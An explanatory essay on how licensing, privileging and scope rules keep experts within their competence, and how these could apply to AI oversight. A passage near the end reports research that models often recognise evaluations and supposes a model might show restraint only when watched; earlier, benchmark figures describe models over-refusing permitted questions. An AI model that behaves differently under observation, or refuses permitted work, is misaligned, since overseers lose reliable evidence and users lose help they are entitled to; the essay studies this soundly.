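# How institutions keep experts within their competence, and what AI oversight can borrow

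## What it means to speak outside one's competence

An expert speaks outside their competence when they give a judgment, as an expert, on a question they lack the knowledge or skill to answer reliably. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing. Courts, hospitals, licensing bodies and professions have rules against it because the people who consult an expert usually cannot tell where the expertise stops. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because a system that did well on the cases its developers tested may answer just as fluently when given a different kind of case.

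The chemist Linus Pauling is the standard human example. He won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against atomic weapons, and later announced that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. According to *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019), researchers ran studies and found no such effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin C tablets paid for the vitamin C campaign.

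Machines can also give advice outside their competence, as the medical case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates. A 60-year-old man asked the chatbot ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and ended up in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. The suggestion of bromide probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*. If so, it was acceptable as chemistry but terrible as dietary advice. The doctors could not verify the man's exchange with the chatbot, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes. A spokesperson for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, responded to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT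 and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* by pointing to service terms that exclude diagnosis and treatment. Houston's *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (2026) reports a broader test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic", though this figure combines ordinary mistakes with answers to questions the chatbots should have declined.

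### What a trespasser lacks

Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, and an expert as someone with enough of the relevant evidence to answer them and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A trespasser may lack either or both. A statistician who reanalyses a drug trial may have the skill but not know what earlier trials found. A lawyer who has read every paper on a disease may lack the training to judge which ones to believe.

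Most trespassing is less visible than Pauling's, because many questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. For instance, explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so a geologist who explains it from geology alone has trespassed, even though they seem to have stayed within their field. On Ballantyne's principle, an expert who recognises this has a reason to lower their confidence, even without new evidence about the extinction, because they formed their belief without some of the evidence or skill that the question requires.

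Ballantyne examines three defences the expert can use to resist that conclusion. First, the other field may have nothing relevant to offer. That is fair to say of astrology, but outsiders dismiss real fields far too easily. Second, the expert's own evidence may settle the matter, but then it is hard to explain why well-informed people are still arguing. Third, the expert's skills may carry over to the other field. Ballantyne expects to hear this defence most, and psychologists have studied for a century how skills carry over, which they call transfer.

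Skills do sometimes transfer. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than untaught boys when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But a small change of setting can prevent transfer. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was presented as a military problem. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. When experimenters told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked the captain's age, about three quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he had only had to add. These studies tested situations far removed from a Nobel laureate's, and they can't show that any particular expert's skills failed to carry over. Ballantyne's other point is that a trespasser has no track record in the new field, and a good record at home is weak evidence about performance elsewhere.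 That point doesn't depend on these studies.

Ballantyne uses the Dunning–Kruger effect to explain why trespassers don't notice that they have left their field. The knowledge a person needs to answer correctly is largely the knowledge they need to recognise a correct answer, so someone who lacks it doesn't sense that anything is wrong. The section on the duty to say "this is outside my field" covers the evidence on how well people and models know their own limits, but Ballantyne's argument is already a reason against any rule that relies on trespassers to report themselves.

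*What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) argues that a good account must condemn even trespassers who never acknowledge what they are doing. It locates the wrong in an abuse of expert authority over people who cannot check the expert's claims. This account is easier to apply to software, because nobody has to settle what a chatbot knows about itself to see that a user had no basis for trusting it on a particular question.

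### When crossing is defensible

Ballantyne suspects that most important questions can be answered only by trespassing, so he does not want experts to stay within their own fields. He concludes instead that nobody should trespass alone. A colleague from the other field who tests an answer and finds it sound gives the trespasser something like an easement, the legal right to cross another person's land. Ballantyne acknowledges that the trespasser still has to judge, without the necessary expertise, whether the colleague represents the field fairly.

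One reply to Ballantyne is that his account treats too much ordinary work as suspect. Fields overlap, competence comes in degrees, and training in one field often brings real competence in part of the next. A kidney specialist who points out that a cancer drug's dose ignores the patient's failing kidneys is making a claim about cancer treatment, but they are not trespassing, and the oncologist ought to listen. The same specialist would be trespassing if they went on to choose between two chemotherapy regimens, because that choice lies outside the overlap. On this view, whether someone is trespassing depends on how much their training bears on the particular claim, and their department is only a rough guide to that.

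Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, partly accept the reply. They agree that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have allowed, but they deny that this is enough. Insiders also have a feel for whom to defer to, which disputes are live and how cautiously to dissent. That feel comes from long experience in the field, which trespassers almost never have. A family doctor who tells parents that a vaccine is safe easily passes their test, because the doctor is relaying the settled view of people whom doctors have learned to rely on. Pauling fails it because he responded to contrary studies with accusations of fraud.

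Everyone in this debate would let the kidney specialist speak, and nobody defends Pauling on vitamin C. They disagree only about cases where the overlap is unclear, and whether the outsider must first show competence or the insider must show that it is missing. In a hospital or a court, the choice of default largely determines the decision.

### Who draws the line

Judging whether someone has spoken outside their competence requires knowing which field the question belongs to. People disagreed about this during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, Levy and Savulescu (2020) argued that outsiders should defer to epidemiologists on epidemiology, but that the response to the pandemic needed many fields, so ethicists who questioned policy were doing their job. An epidemiologist who tells an economist to stay out of the lockdown debate assumes that lockdowns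 are an epidemiological question.

The opposite abuse also occurred. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* describes scientists from unrelated fields publishing on the medicine of COVID-19, and suggests that people who work with any kind of data may feel entitled to analyse COVID-19 data. It does not count these scientists. Counting them from publication records would be difficult, because the records do not show what other training an author has, and a musicologist may have good reason to write about the pandemic's effect on music.

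Accusing opponents of speaking outside their competence is a useful way to discredit them, because each side in a dispute can define the field so that its own members are the experts. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* makes this accusation against the national panel behind Canada's breast-screening guidelines. Nephrologists (kidney doctors) chaired the panel in 2011 and 2018, and it included no breast surgeon, radiologist, pathologist or oncologist. A defender could answer that the panel's task was to weigh evidence for family doctors and nurses, which is a skill of its own, and that specialists who screen for a living have a stake in how much screening there is.

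Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that an outsider who asks "meta-experts" to rate the experts must then decide which meta-experts to trust. Levy thinks people can extend existing trust to new sources but can't build it from nothing. An institution that draws a boundary around an expert's competence is therefore asking for trust, and it helps if the boundary is written down and someone is accountable for it. Even then the boundary will be imprecise, as an English court found in the case of the neuropathologist Waney Squier (discussed in the section on discipline).

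The charge of speaking outside one's competence is easy to make, so it has to be kept separate from charges of dishonesty and of holding a minority view. Dishonesty means saying what one doesn't believe, and people who speak outside their competence are usually sincere. Holding a minority view means disagreeing with one's colleagues, which experts can do. On Ballantyne's notion of expertise, they can also be wrong, as Newton was about a good deal of physics while remaining an expert in the physics of his day. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) goes further and argues that some major discoveries depended on outsiders. Incompetence means lacking the evidence or skill needed to answer the question. A tribunal that infers incompetence from an unpopular conclusion has not examined the evidence and skill behind that conclusion.

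### The two boundaries of an AI system

For an AI system, the vague word "field" can be replaced with two things that are easier to write down, what the system may do and where it has been tested. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and answers for it, states what the system may do. That statement is the system's scope, and a request it excludes is an out-of-scope request, even if the system could have answered it well. The system's verified domain is the set of tasks and conditions in which someone has tested it and found it good enough. An input unlike the data on which developers trained or tested the system is out-of-distribution, even when its topic is permitted.

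Suppose a hospital deploys an assistant to answer adults' questions about blood-pressure medicines.

| | Resembles the tested cases | Unlike the tested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Within scope | An adult on one common tablet asks whether to take it with food | An adult with a transplanted kidney and a rare metabolic disease, unlike any patient in the test set, asks the same thing |
| Out of scope | An adult asks about a cholesterol tablet, which the developer tested thoroughly and the hospital has not approved | A parent sends a photograph of a child's rash |

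The transplant patient's question is the worrying one because nobody knows how good the answer will be. A filter that checks topics will still let it through, since the topic is allowed and the wording is ordinary. Unfamiliarity is a reason to doubt the answer, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong. By contrast, the assistant would probably get the cholesterol question right, but it should still decline because the hospital has not agreed to take responsibility for the result.

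Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws nearly the same distinction. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) says a system should identify cases it was not designed or approved for, and also cases where its answers are unreliable. Its example is a program that names bird species. Given a picture of an apple, the program should report that it finds no bird; given a blurred picture of a bird, it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. The blurred picture is an example of low confidence, however, which is not quite the same as unfamiliarity, because a program can be very confident about a bird it has never seen.

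A verified domain can also become outdated even if the written scope doesn't change. If the hospital opens a transplant clinic, patients who were rare in testing become common. This is distribution shift, a change over time or place in the kind of inputs a system receives. It may not be detectable from any single question.

### Four jobs and two errors

Any arrangement for keeping experts or machines within their competence must set limits, detect breaches, stop them or redirect the question, and correct what goes wrong. In the bromide case, OpenAI's terms set a limit. But if the man's account is right, no safeguard detected or stopped the shift from a question about salt to one about treatment, and a hospital had to correct what went wrong.

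A speaker can stop at the limit of their competence without flatly refusing. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), counts an agent's response to an out-of-scope question as proper if the agent acknowledges its limits, asks the user to clarify, or stops. It counts inventing details to look helpful as a failure.

Noticing and stopping can each go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance is answering a case that the system or expert should have declined, and a false refusal is declining a case that they should have answered. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors at the boundary of permission. It gave 20 freely downloadable language models written instructions for 21 narrow roles, then asked them permitted questions and 3,351 plainly off-topic exam questions. (The off-topic questions are out-of-scope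 requests in the sense used here. The paper labels them OOD for "out-of-domain", though elsewhere OOD usually means out-of-distribution.) In English, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 99.9% of the off-topic questions but accepted only 73.1% of the permitted ones. Meta's Llama-3.3 accepted 99.6% of the permitted questions but refused only 69.7% of the off-topic ones.

Which model is better depends on what people ask and how much harm each kind of error does. If 50 of 1,000 questions were off-topic, then at those rates Mistral would wrongly refuse about 255 and wrongly answer almost none, while Llama would wrongly refuse about 4 and wrongly answer about 15. Choosing Mistral would therefore mean about 250 more wrong refusals to prevent about 15 wrong answers, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least about 17 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That might well be true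 for a dosing assistant, but it probably isn't for a shop's help desk. If half the questions were off-topic and both errors were equally harmful, the two models would do about equally well.

A better system can reduce both errors at once, at least where the off-topic questions are as obvious as they are in this test. The largest Qwen-3 model tested got about 99% on both counts. The test dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. It does not cover cases like the transplant patient's, where the question is on topic.

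An ordinary accuracy score does not show the trade-off between false acceptances and false refusals. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that a model that invents an answer whenever it lacks evidence can get the same benchmark score as one that declines, if the benchmark gives both responses zero marks. A deployer must count the two errors separately to know which kind of model it has bought.

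## Licences: entry tests and written limits on scope

A medical licence is the government's permission to do work that the law closes to everyone else. Medical boards grant it based on a new doctor's education, examination results and supervised training, without measuring how often the doctor wrongly answers or wrongly declines a question. The licence contains very little about where the doctor's competence ends. Hospitals, insurers and the doctor's own judgment set most of those limits, so anyone who wants to license AI systems in the same way has to decide what will take their place.

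### From examination to renewal

A doctor in the United States first earns a medical degree and passes the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which cover basic science, clinical knowledge and the management of patients. They treat patients under supervision as a resident for at least a year and usually several. A state medical board checks the records and grants the licence, which the doctor renews every few years, generally by showing that they have kept up their education. Each hospital then decides which procedures the doctor may perform there. If something goes wrong, the board can fine the doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it reports such actions to a national data bank, according to an outline by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

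An examination samples a doctor's knowledge with a small fraction of the questions that examiners could ask. During a residency, supervisors see how the doctor behaves on an ordinary night shift, including whether the doctor phones a colleague when a case is too difficult to handle alone.

### Three ways of limiting a licence

Most American doctors have a medical licence that isn't restricted by specialty. A dermatologist may legally remove a gallbladder, but hardly any hospital would allow it, and the dermatologist would be easy to sue. These practical limits are weakest where no institution such as a hospital oversees the work, for instance when a doctor trained in another specialty sells cosmetic surgery from a private office.

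State law more directly limits nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training who diagnose and treat patients. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners sorts states by how much these nurses may do alone. In full-practice states, they assess patients, order tests and prescribe on their own authority. In reduced-practice states, they need a standing agreement with another clinician for at least one part of that work. In restricted-practice states, another clinician must supervise or direct at least one part of it throughout the nurse's career.

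Statutory scope defines what a professional is permitted to do, which can change even when their knowledge doesn't. A nurse practitioner gains authority by moving from a restricted-practice state to a full-practice one, without having learned anything new. The hospital's decision not to approve its assistant for questions about cholesterol tablets is also a limit on permission. An advantage of statutory scope is that outsiders can check it. A pharmacist can find out whether a prescriber had the authority to write a prescription without assessing how well they understood the drug.

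Engineers have to judge their own fitness for each job. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics requires them to accept an assignment only if education or experience has qualified them in the specific technical field, and not to sign plans on subjects outside their competence. An engineer may still coordinate a whole project if a qualified engineer signs each part. This is a practical way to handle Ballantyne's hybridized questions, because a competent person is responsible for each field without anyone having to master them all.

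American actuaries, who estimate the future costs of insurers and pension funds, have a more exact version of the same rule. Before signing a statement of actuarial opinion, an actuary must have the specified education and at least three years of responsible experience, and must complete 30 hours of continuing education a year. Some opinions on insurers' annual accounts require more. Actuaries judge for themselves whether they meet the standard, which the profession calls the "look in the mirror" test.

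Ballantyne argues that trespassers don't notice they have left their field, which is a problem for any such test. The problem is smaller for the actuarial rule than for the engineers' rule, because an actuary who overrates their own understanding can still count their years of experience correctly, and the signature leaves a record of who claimed to be qualified.

### How boards learn of breaches

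Licensing boards rely mainly on complaints. In Colorado, for example, anyone who thinks a licensed counsellor is giving a banned treatment can complain to a regulatory board. The complaint starts a review that can end in a fine, probation or the loss of the licence, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

Complaints reveal only the breaches that somebody notices. A patient has no reason to complain if a doctor works outside their specialty and the treatment happens to succeed, and a patient who is harmed may blame the disease. The number of complaints or disciplined doctors is therefore a poor guide to how often professionals go beyond their competence.

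A licence for AI needn't share this weakness. A deployer can log every question and answer and have clinicians read a random sample, which no board could do with the conversations in a doctor's office. But deployers may not bother unless the licence requires it.

### Free speech as a limit on licensing

Much professional work consists of speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Mats Järlström, an engineer trained in Sweden who had no Oregon licence, began studying the timing of yellow traffic lights after a camera caught his wife running a red light. Oregon's engineering board investigated him for two years and fined him $500. *Oregon Engineer Scores Win in Court* (Wilson, 2017), written for the law firm that represented him, attributes the fine to Järlström's public discussion of the mathematics of traffic lights, while NSPE's *Federal Court Ruling Preserves “Professional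 Engineer” Designation* (2019) attributes it to his calling himself an engineer.

The court protected him on both counts. In December 2018 Beckerman, the magistrate judge in *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge et al* (2018), granted part of what each side had asked for. *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit* (Wilson, 2019) reports a permanent injunction that lets Järlström discuss his theories and use the word "engineer". The judge struck the bare word "engineer" from two provisions about titles. The board's own notice, *Judge Issues Opinion and Order in U.S. District Court for Oregon* (OSBEELS, 2019), emphasises that the judge left "professional engineer" as a protected title and found nothing unconstitutional in the rules on who may practise engineering. Oregon can therefore still stop an unlicensed person from designing a bridge. Järlström also had a point about traffic lights, since the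 Institute of Transportation Engineers included his correction for turning drivers in its 2020 guidelines.

Kaley Chiles, the plaintiff in *Chiles v. Salazar*, is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing gender transition. Colorado argued that the law regulated a treatment, even though the treatment consisted of words. On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by eight votes to one. It held that the law, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, discriminated based on viewpoint, and sent the case back to the lower courts because they had not reviewed the law strictly enough.

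Colorado had pointed out that states have long licensed medicine and let patients sue for malpractice. The majority replied that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession and have not dictated a professional's views. It added that a malpractice claim succeeds only if the patient proves that a breach of the duty of care caused an injury, whereas Colorado could punish a counsellor simply for what they said.

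Entry examinations are safe under this reasoning. A rule that forbids licensed professionals to advise on subjects in which they have no training is a harder case. It restricts speech by its subject but doesn't favour either side of a dispute. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law of this kind would raise "a different and more difficult question", which the Court left open.

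Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* argues that every rule about the content of professional speech, including the duty to tell patients about risks, must now meet the Court's most demanding test. This overstates the ruling on informed consent, which the majority expressly treated differently because it accompanies a physical procedure. Suzanne Goldberg of Columbia Law School, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation*, expects little effect on specialties that involve more than talking. People in professions that consist mostly of advice have more reason to worry. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation examines what the ruling could mean for disciplinary proceedings and malpractice suits.

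Colorado also conceded that life coaches and other people without a licence could lawfully offer the advice it had forbidden Chiles to give. A rule that binds only licence holders also doesn't cover most general-purpose chatbots, because they have no licence.

### Written limits for software

US device law limits software through its intended use. Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention largely from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A tool that flags suspicious lesions on lung scans, for example, has a use narrow enough to test thoroughly.

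Intended use is a weaker limit on a general chatbot. If the maker disclaims medical use, the chatbot may not count as a device, even if many people ask it about their diet. Doctors can also use a cleared device for purposes the FDA never reviewed, because the agency regulates the product and leaves medical practice to the states. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* raised the opposite concern, that under the FDA's recently changed policies, tools that combine complex clinical data might automatically count as devices whatever their intended use.

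The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that begin in stages, uses the similar idea of intended purpose. A system's intended purpose is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Organisations that deploy a high-risk system must follow its instructions. A deployer that repurposes an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool could therefore become responsible for proving that the tool is safe.

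A stated intended use can be broader than the tests behind it. The blood-pressure assistant's intended use would cover the transplant patient even if the maker had never tested it on anyone similar. Regulators can ask for evidence about such groups, but a reader can't tell from the wording of the intended use that the evidence is missing.

Several US states have gone further for mental health. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work. Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply a health professional's licence. After *Chiles*, the laws on titles and claims look easier to defend than laws on what a chatbot may discuss, because the Court listed fraud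 among the traditional exceptions to free speech. A chatbot's claim to be a licensed doctor would be false, whereas Järlström was an engineer by training. But the case did not involve software, and how much protection a chatbot's output deserves is a separate question.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

Bressman and colleagues want to license generative AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They argue that device clearance suits a single manufacturer with a narrow tool. One company may build a generative model, another may adapt it and a third may add plug-ins, with nobody clearly accountable for the result. Penn LDI sets out their plan beside the human system:

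| Stage | What they propose for AI |
|---|---|
| Entry | An AI version of the national board examinations, for each competence the developer claims, followed by a supervised pilot at an accredited health system |
| Scope | A list of approved functions, with the patients, the degree of autonomy and the clinician oversight for each |
| Local permission | A hospital committee chooses functions from within that scope, monitors results, and can withdraw a function or switch the model off |
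| Retesting | An annual run of updated tests for each competence, with reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A board that hears complaints, can require fixes, suspend or revoke the licence, and publishes a database of disciplined models |

Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme, the FDA would assess systems before release, and state medical boards would handle discipline. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for systems with restricted licences and for high-risk functions, and developers would take on liability as their systems acted more independently.

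The plan doesn't fix a pass mark. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed one in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. As Bergman explained to Penn LDI, the AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three USMLE steps and on any relevant specialty examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The resulting licence would cover a defined scope in that particular setting, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing, and would expire after a year or two unless renewed. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the scheme, and states could add their own rules on top. (Utah already allows AI to prescribe some drugs.)

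A median score is a stricter standard than human doctors face, since far more than half of them pass. But it would probably exclude few of the leading models, because models have done well on USMLE-style questions for years. Most of the protection would have to come from the supervised period and the limits on scope.

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and welcomed its flexibility. But they thought some central regulation would probably still be necessary, because somebody has to assess each model's potential for harm before it is used with patients. They also asked who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions and errors. The proposal's sliding scale partly answers this but leaves room for dispute in the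 middle, where a clinician nominally supervises a system that does most of the work. Finally, they questioned whether medical boards, which know how to assess people, could acquire the expertise to assess models.

A rival scheme makes it much harder for a regulator to narrow a licence. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, treats a company running clinical AI as a new kind of healthcare provider. Licences normally begin with two provisional years, during which the state's licensing director can cap the number of patients, restrict the system to certain diseases or require doctors to review its work. To get a full licence, the company must show that its system performs at least as well as human clinicians. If the director has not decided on an application by the deadline, usually 90 days after the application is complete, the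 applicant can get a temporary provisional licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements.

The director would need a two-thirds vote of a nine-member advisory board to adopt a general rule that materially restricts the scope of licensed systems, so any four members could block one. The director would also have to publish findings that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients and that the rule is the least restrictive way to address it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, with the same vote requirement. It is posted as a draft submitted by a member, a stage before adoption.

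The Cicero Institute defends the two-thirds vote as protection against "professional turf wars". The worry is reasonable, because professions do use scope rules to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law. But clinicians would hold only four of the nine seats on the proposed AI board, so they could not impose a restriction alone even if it required only a simple majority.

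The bill is also less permissive than its voting rule suggests. A system stays within its scope only if it acts consistently with the "validated technical specifications", training data, intended use and performance parameters that the company submitted. This brings the legal scope close to the verified domain. The two can still differ, because the training data may cover tasks on which the system was never tested, and because the company writes the submission.

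The bill's default is the larger problem for unfamiliar cases. It presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific safety risk backed by data, and those data are missing for patients unlike those in the tests. The bill also lets companies bypass limits on location and patient numbers for certain consenting patients with a doctor's referral or attestation, including people with several chronic conditions. The argument for including these patients is that the existing system may serve them badly, but they are also more likely than most to have combinations of illnesses that the tests did not cover.

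### What a pass proves about a model

All of these schemes rely on an entry test, which can only sample a candidate's abilities. Examiners infer the rest because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain why a patient's potassium is dangerously high can almost certainly read the number on the laboratory report, so nobody examines doctors on reading numbers. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that institutions have long depended on competent-looking work coming from competent people, and that AI breaks this link by making plausible work easier to produce than to check.

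*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 136 questions, made three close variants of each and gave every version to every model six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required four correct tries on all four versions of a question, their average fell to 86%.

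Much of that fall comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose a model tries each of four versions of a question six times and makes one error, on the fourth version. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or about 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries at the fourth version, and only five of them avoid the error, so the model's consistency score for that group of questions is 5/15, or 33%.

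The 86% figure doesn't show that models are less consistent than doctors, because nobody gave people the repeated test, and they might do no better. Volunteers working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

Across 19 kinds of task, models tended to do better on those that people found harder (the rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did especially badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The researchers deliberately kept questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the results don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Even so, a licensing examiner who asks hard questions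 and assumes that models can answer the easy ones would miss many of their weaknesses.

A model can also answer one question correctly and fail a close variant. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while all the models together made only 11 errors in 324 tries at the other three. An examiner who chose one of those three would have seen almost nothing wrong. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail in a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise. A patient who matches the textbook except in one respect presents a similar difficulty, though these questions weren't clinical.

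The answer key can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge, and reports that 16 of the 99 questions reviewed closely had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. A candidate who gave the right answer every time would have scored at most about 84% on that set. Medical licensing questions are checked more thoroughly, but a new examination written for AI would need the same care before anyone set a pass mark.

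Even a well-made test certifies only the version of a model that took it. A doctor's knowledge changes gradually after an examination, but a developer can replace a model in a day. Google retired one of the models Kelly and colleagues had used while writing their questions, and sent requests for it to a successor before the main tests began. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 were released after question-writing ended in late July 2026, and the results appeared in November. An annual retest would have missed most of these changes.

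Updates often help. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% on the consistency measure, against 50% for Fable 5.1. But the gain can depend on the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the older GPT-6 Astra by 92% to 83% at the highest setting, but scored 74% to the older model's 81% at the lowest. The gap at the lowest setting is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer version will pass because the old one did. Lovén suggests borrowing from aviation, where pilots need a type rating for particular aircraft as well as a general certificate. A similar AI licence would name the model version and the effort setting, and changing either would require at least a partial retest.

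The Cicero Institute bill requires companies to keep a copy of every deployed version for two years, so that auditors can replay a patient's case. It exempts components the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. In many products, that model does most of the reasoning, and its developer can change it without involving the licence holder.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models of the time could tell test conversations from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Recognising a test doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, so it matters less for an examination of medical facts than for one of restraint. A model that declines out-of-scope requests when it detects an examiner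 might still answer them for a patient, just as a driver may keep to the speed limit only during the driving test. A supervisor can get better evidence of restraint by checking real cases without the model being able to tell which ones.

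## Supervised first cases and permission task by task

Hospitals use a system called privileging to decide which procedures each doctor may perform, and they check a new doctor's work on real cases. A surgeon may have permission to remove gallbladders at one hospital but not at another, and lack permission to remove a pancreas at either. In 2026 Utah began letting AI systems prescribe on similar terms, one narrow task at a time, with doctors reviewing the first cases.

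### How a hospital grants a privilege

The clinician applies, usually on a form that lists the procedures of their specialty. Hospitals group routine work into core privileges, for which recent training is normally enough, and ask for separate evidence for anything harder or newer. For a complex operation, a hospital might want a log of 20 such operations from the past two years, their outcomes, and a reference from someone who saw the applicant operate. Staff confirm the applicant's training and past jobs directly with the places where they trained and worked. The head of department makes a recommendation, a committee of doctors reviews it, and the hospital's governing board decides.

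The Joint Commission, which accredits most large American hospitals, introduced two kinds of monitoring in 2007. Focused professional practice evaluation is a limited period of close review after every new privilege, even for an experienced clinician. A colleague called a proctor may watch the first few cases in the operating theatre, or a reviewer may read the charts afterwards. Hospitals also use focused evaluation when someone raises doubts about an established clinician. Ongoing professional practice evaluation covers everyone else. The hospital collects figures on outcomes such as infections and unplanned second operations, and reviews them for each clinician at least once a year.

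Privileges expire, usually after two or three years. To renew one, the clinician must show that they still perform the procedure, and a surgeon who has stopped can lose the privilege without having done anything wrong. Renewal is weakest as a check on rare procedures, because a surgeon who does three a year produces too few results to reveal a pattern.

### Do case counts and proctors predict results?

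On average, surgeons who perform an operation more often get better results. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2003), in *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States*, studied about 474,000 Medicare patients who had one of eight major operations. For each operation, patients of surgeons who rarely performed it were more likely to die than patients of those who performed it often. The adjusted odds of death were 3.6 times as high for removal of part of the pancreas but only 1.24 times as high for lung surgery, so a single minimum for every procedure would make little sense. Some of the difference may arise because good surgeons attract more patients.

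A surgeon's results can keep improving with experience long after the surgeon has met any hospital's minimum number of cases. In *The Surgical Learning Curve for Prostate Cancer Control After Radical Prostatectomy* (2007), Vickers and colleagues estimated that cancer returned within five years in 17.9% of patients whose surgeon had done 10 earlier operations, and in 10.7% of those whose surgeon had done 250.

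Evidence on proctoring is thinner, and the best support is indirect. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons for a video of one gastric bypass each, and had other surgeons rate the videos without knowing who was operating. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications 14.5% of the time, against 5.2% for the top quarter. An expert can apparently learn a lot about a surgeon's skill from watching one operation. But hospital proctors usually know the person they are watching, and may have to work with them for years.

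A proctor also sees only the patients who happen to come first. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a Washington Supreme Court case, involved a urologist who had done two proctored prostate operations with a surgical robot. His first patient without a proctor was severely obese and had had earlier abdominal surgery. The robot's maker had advised new users to avoid such patients. The operation led to serious complications. The hospital had given the urologist permission for the procedure in general, but his supervised cases supported permission only for simpler patients.

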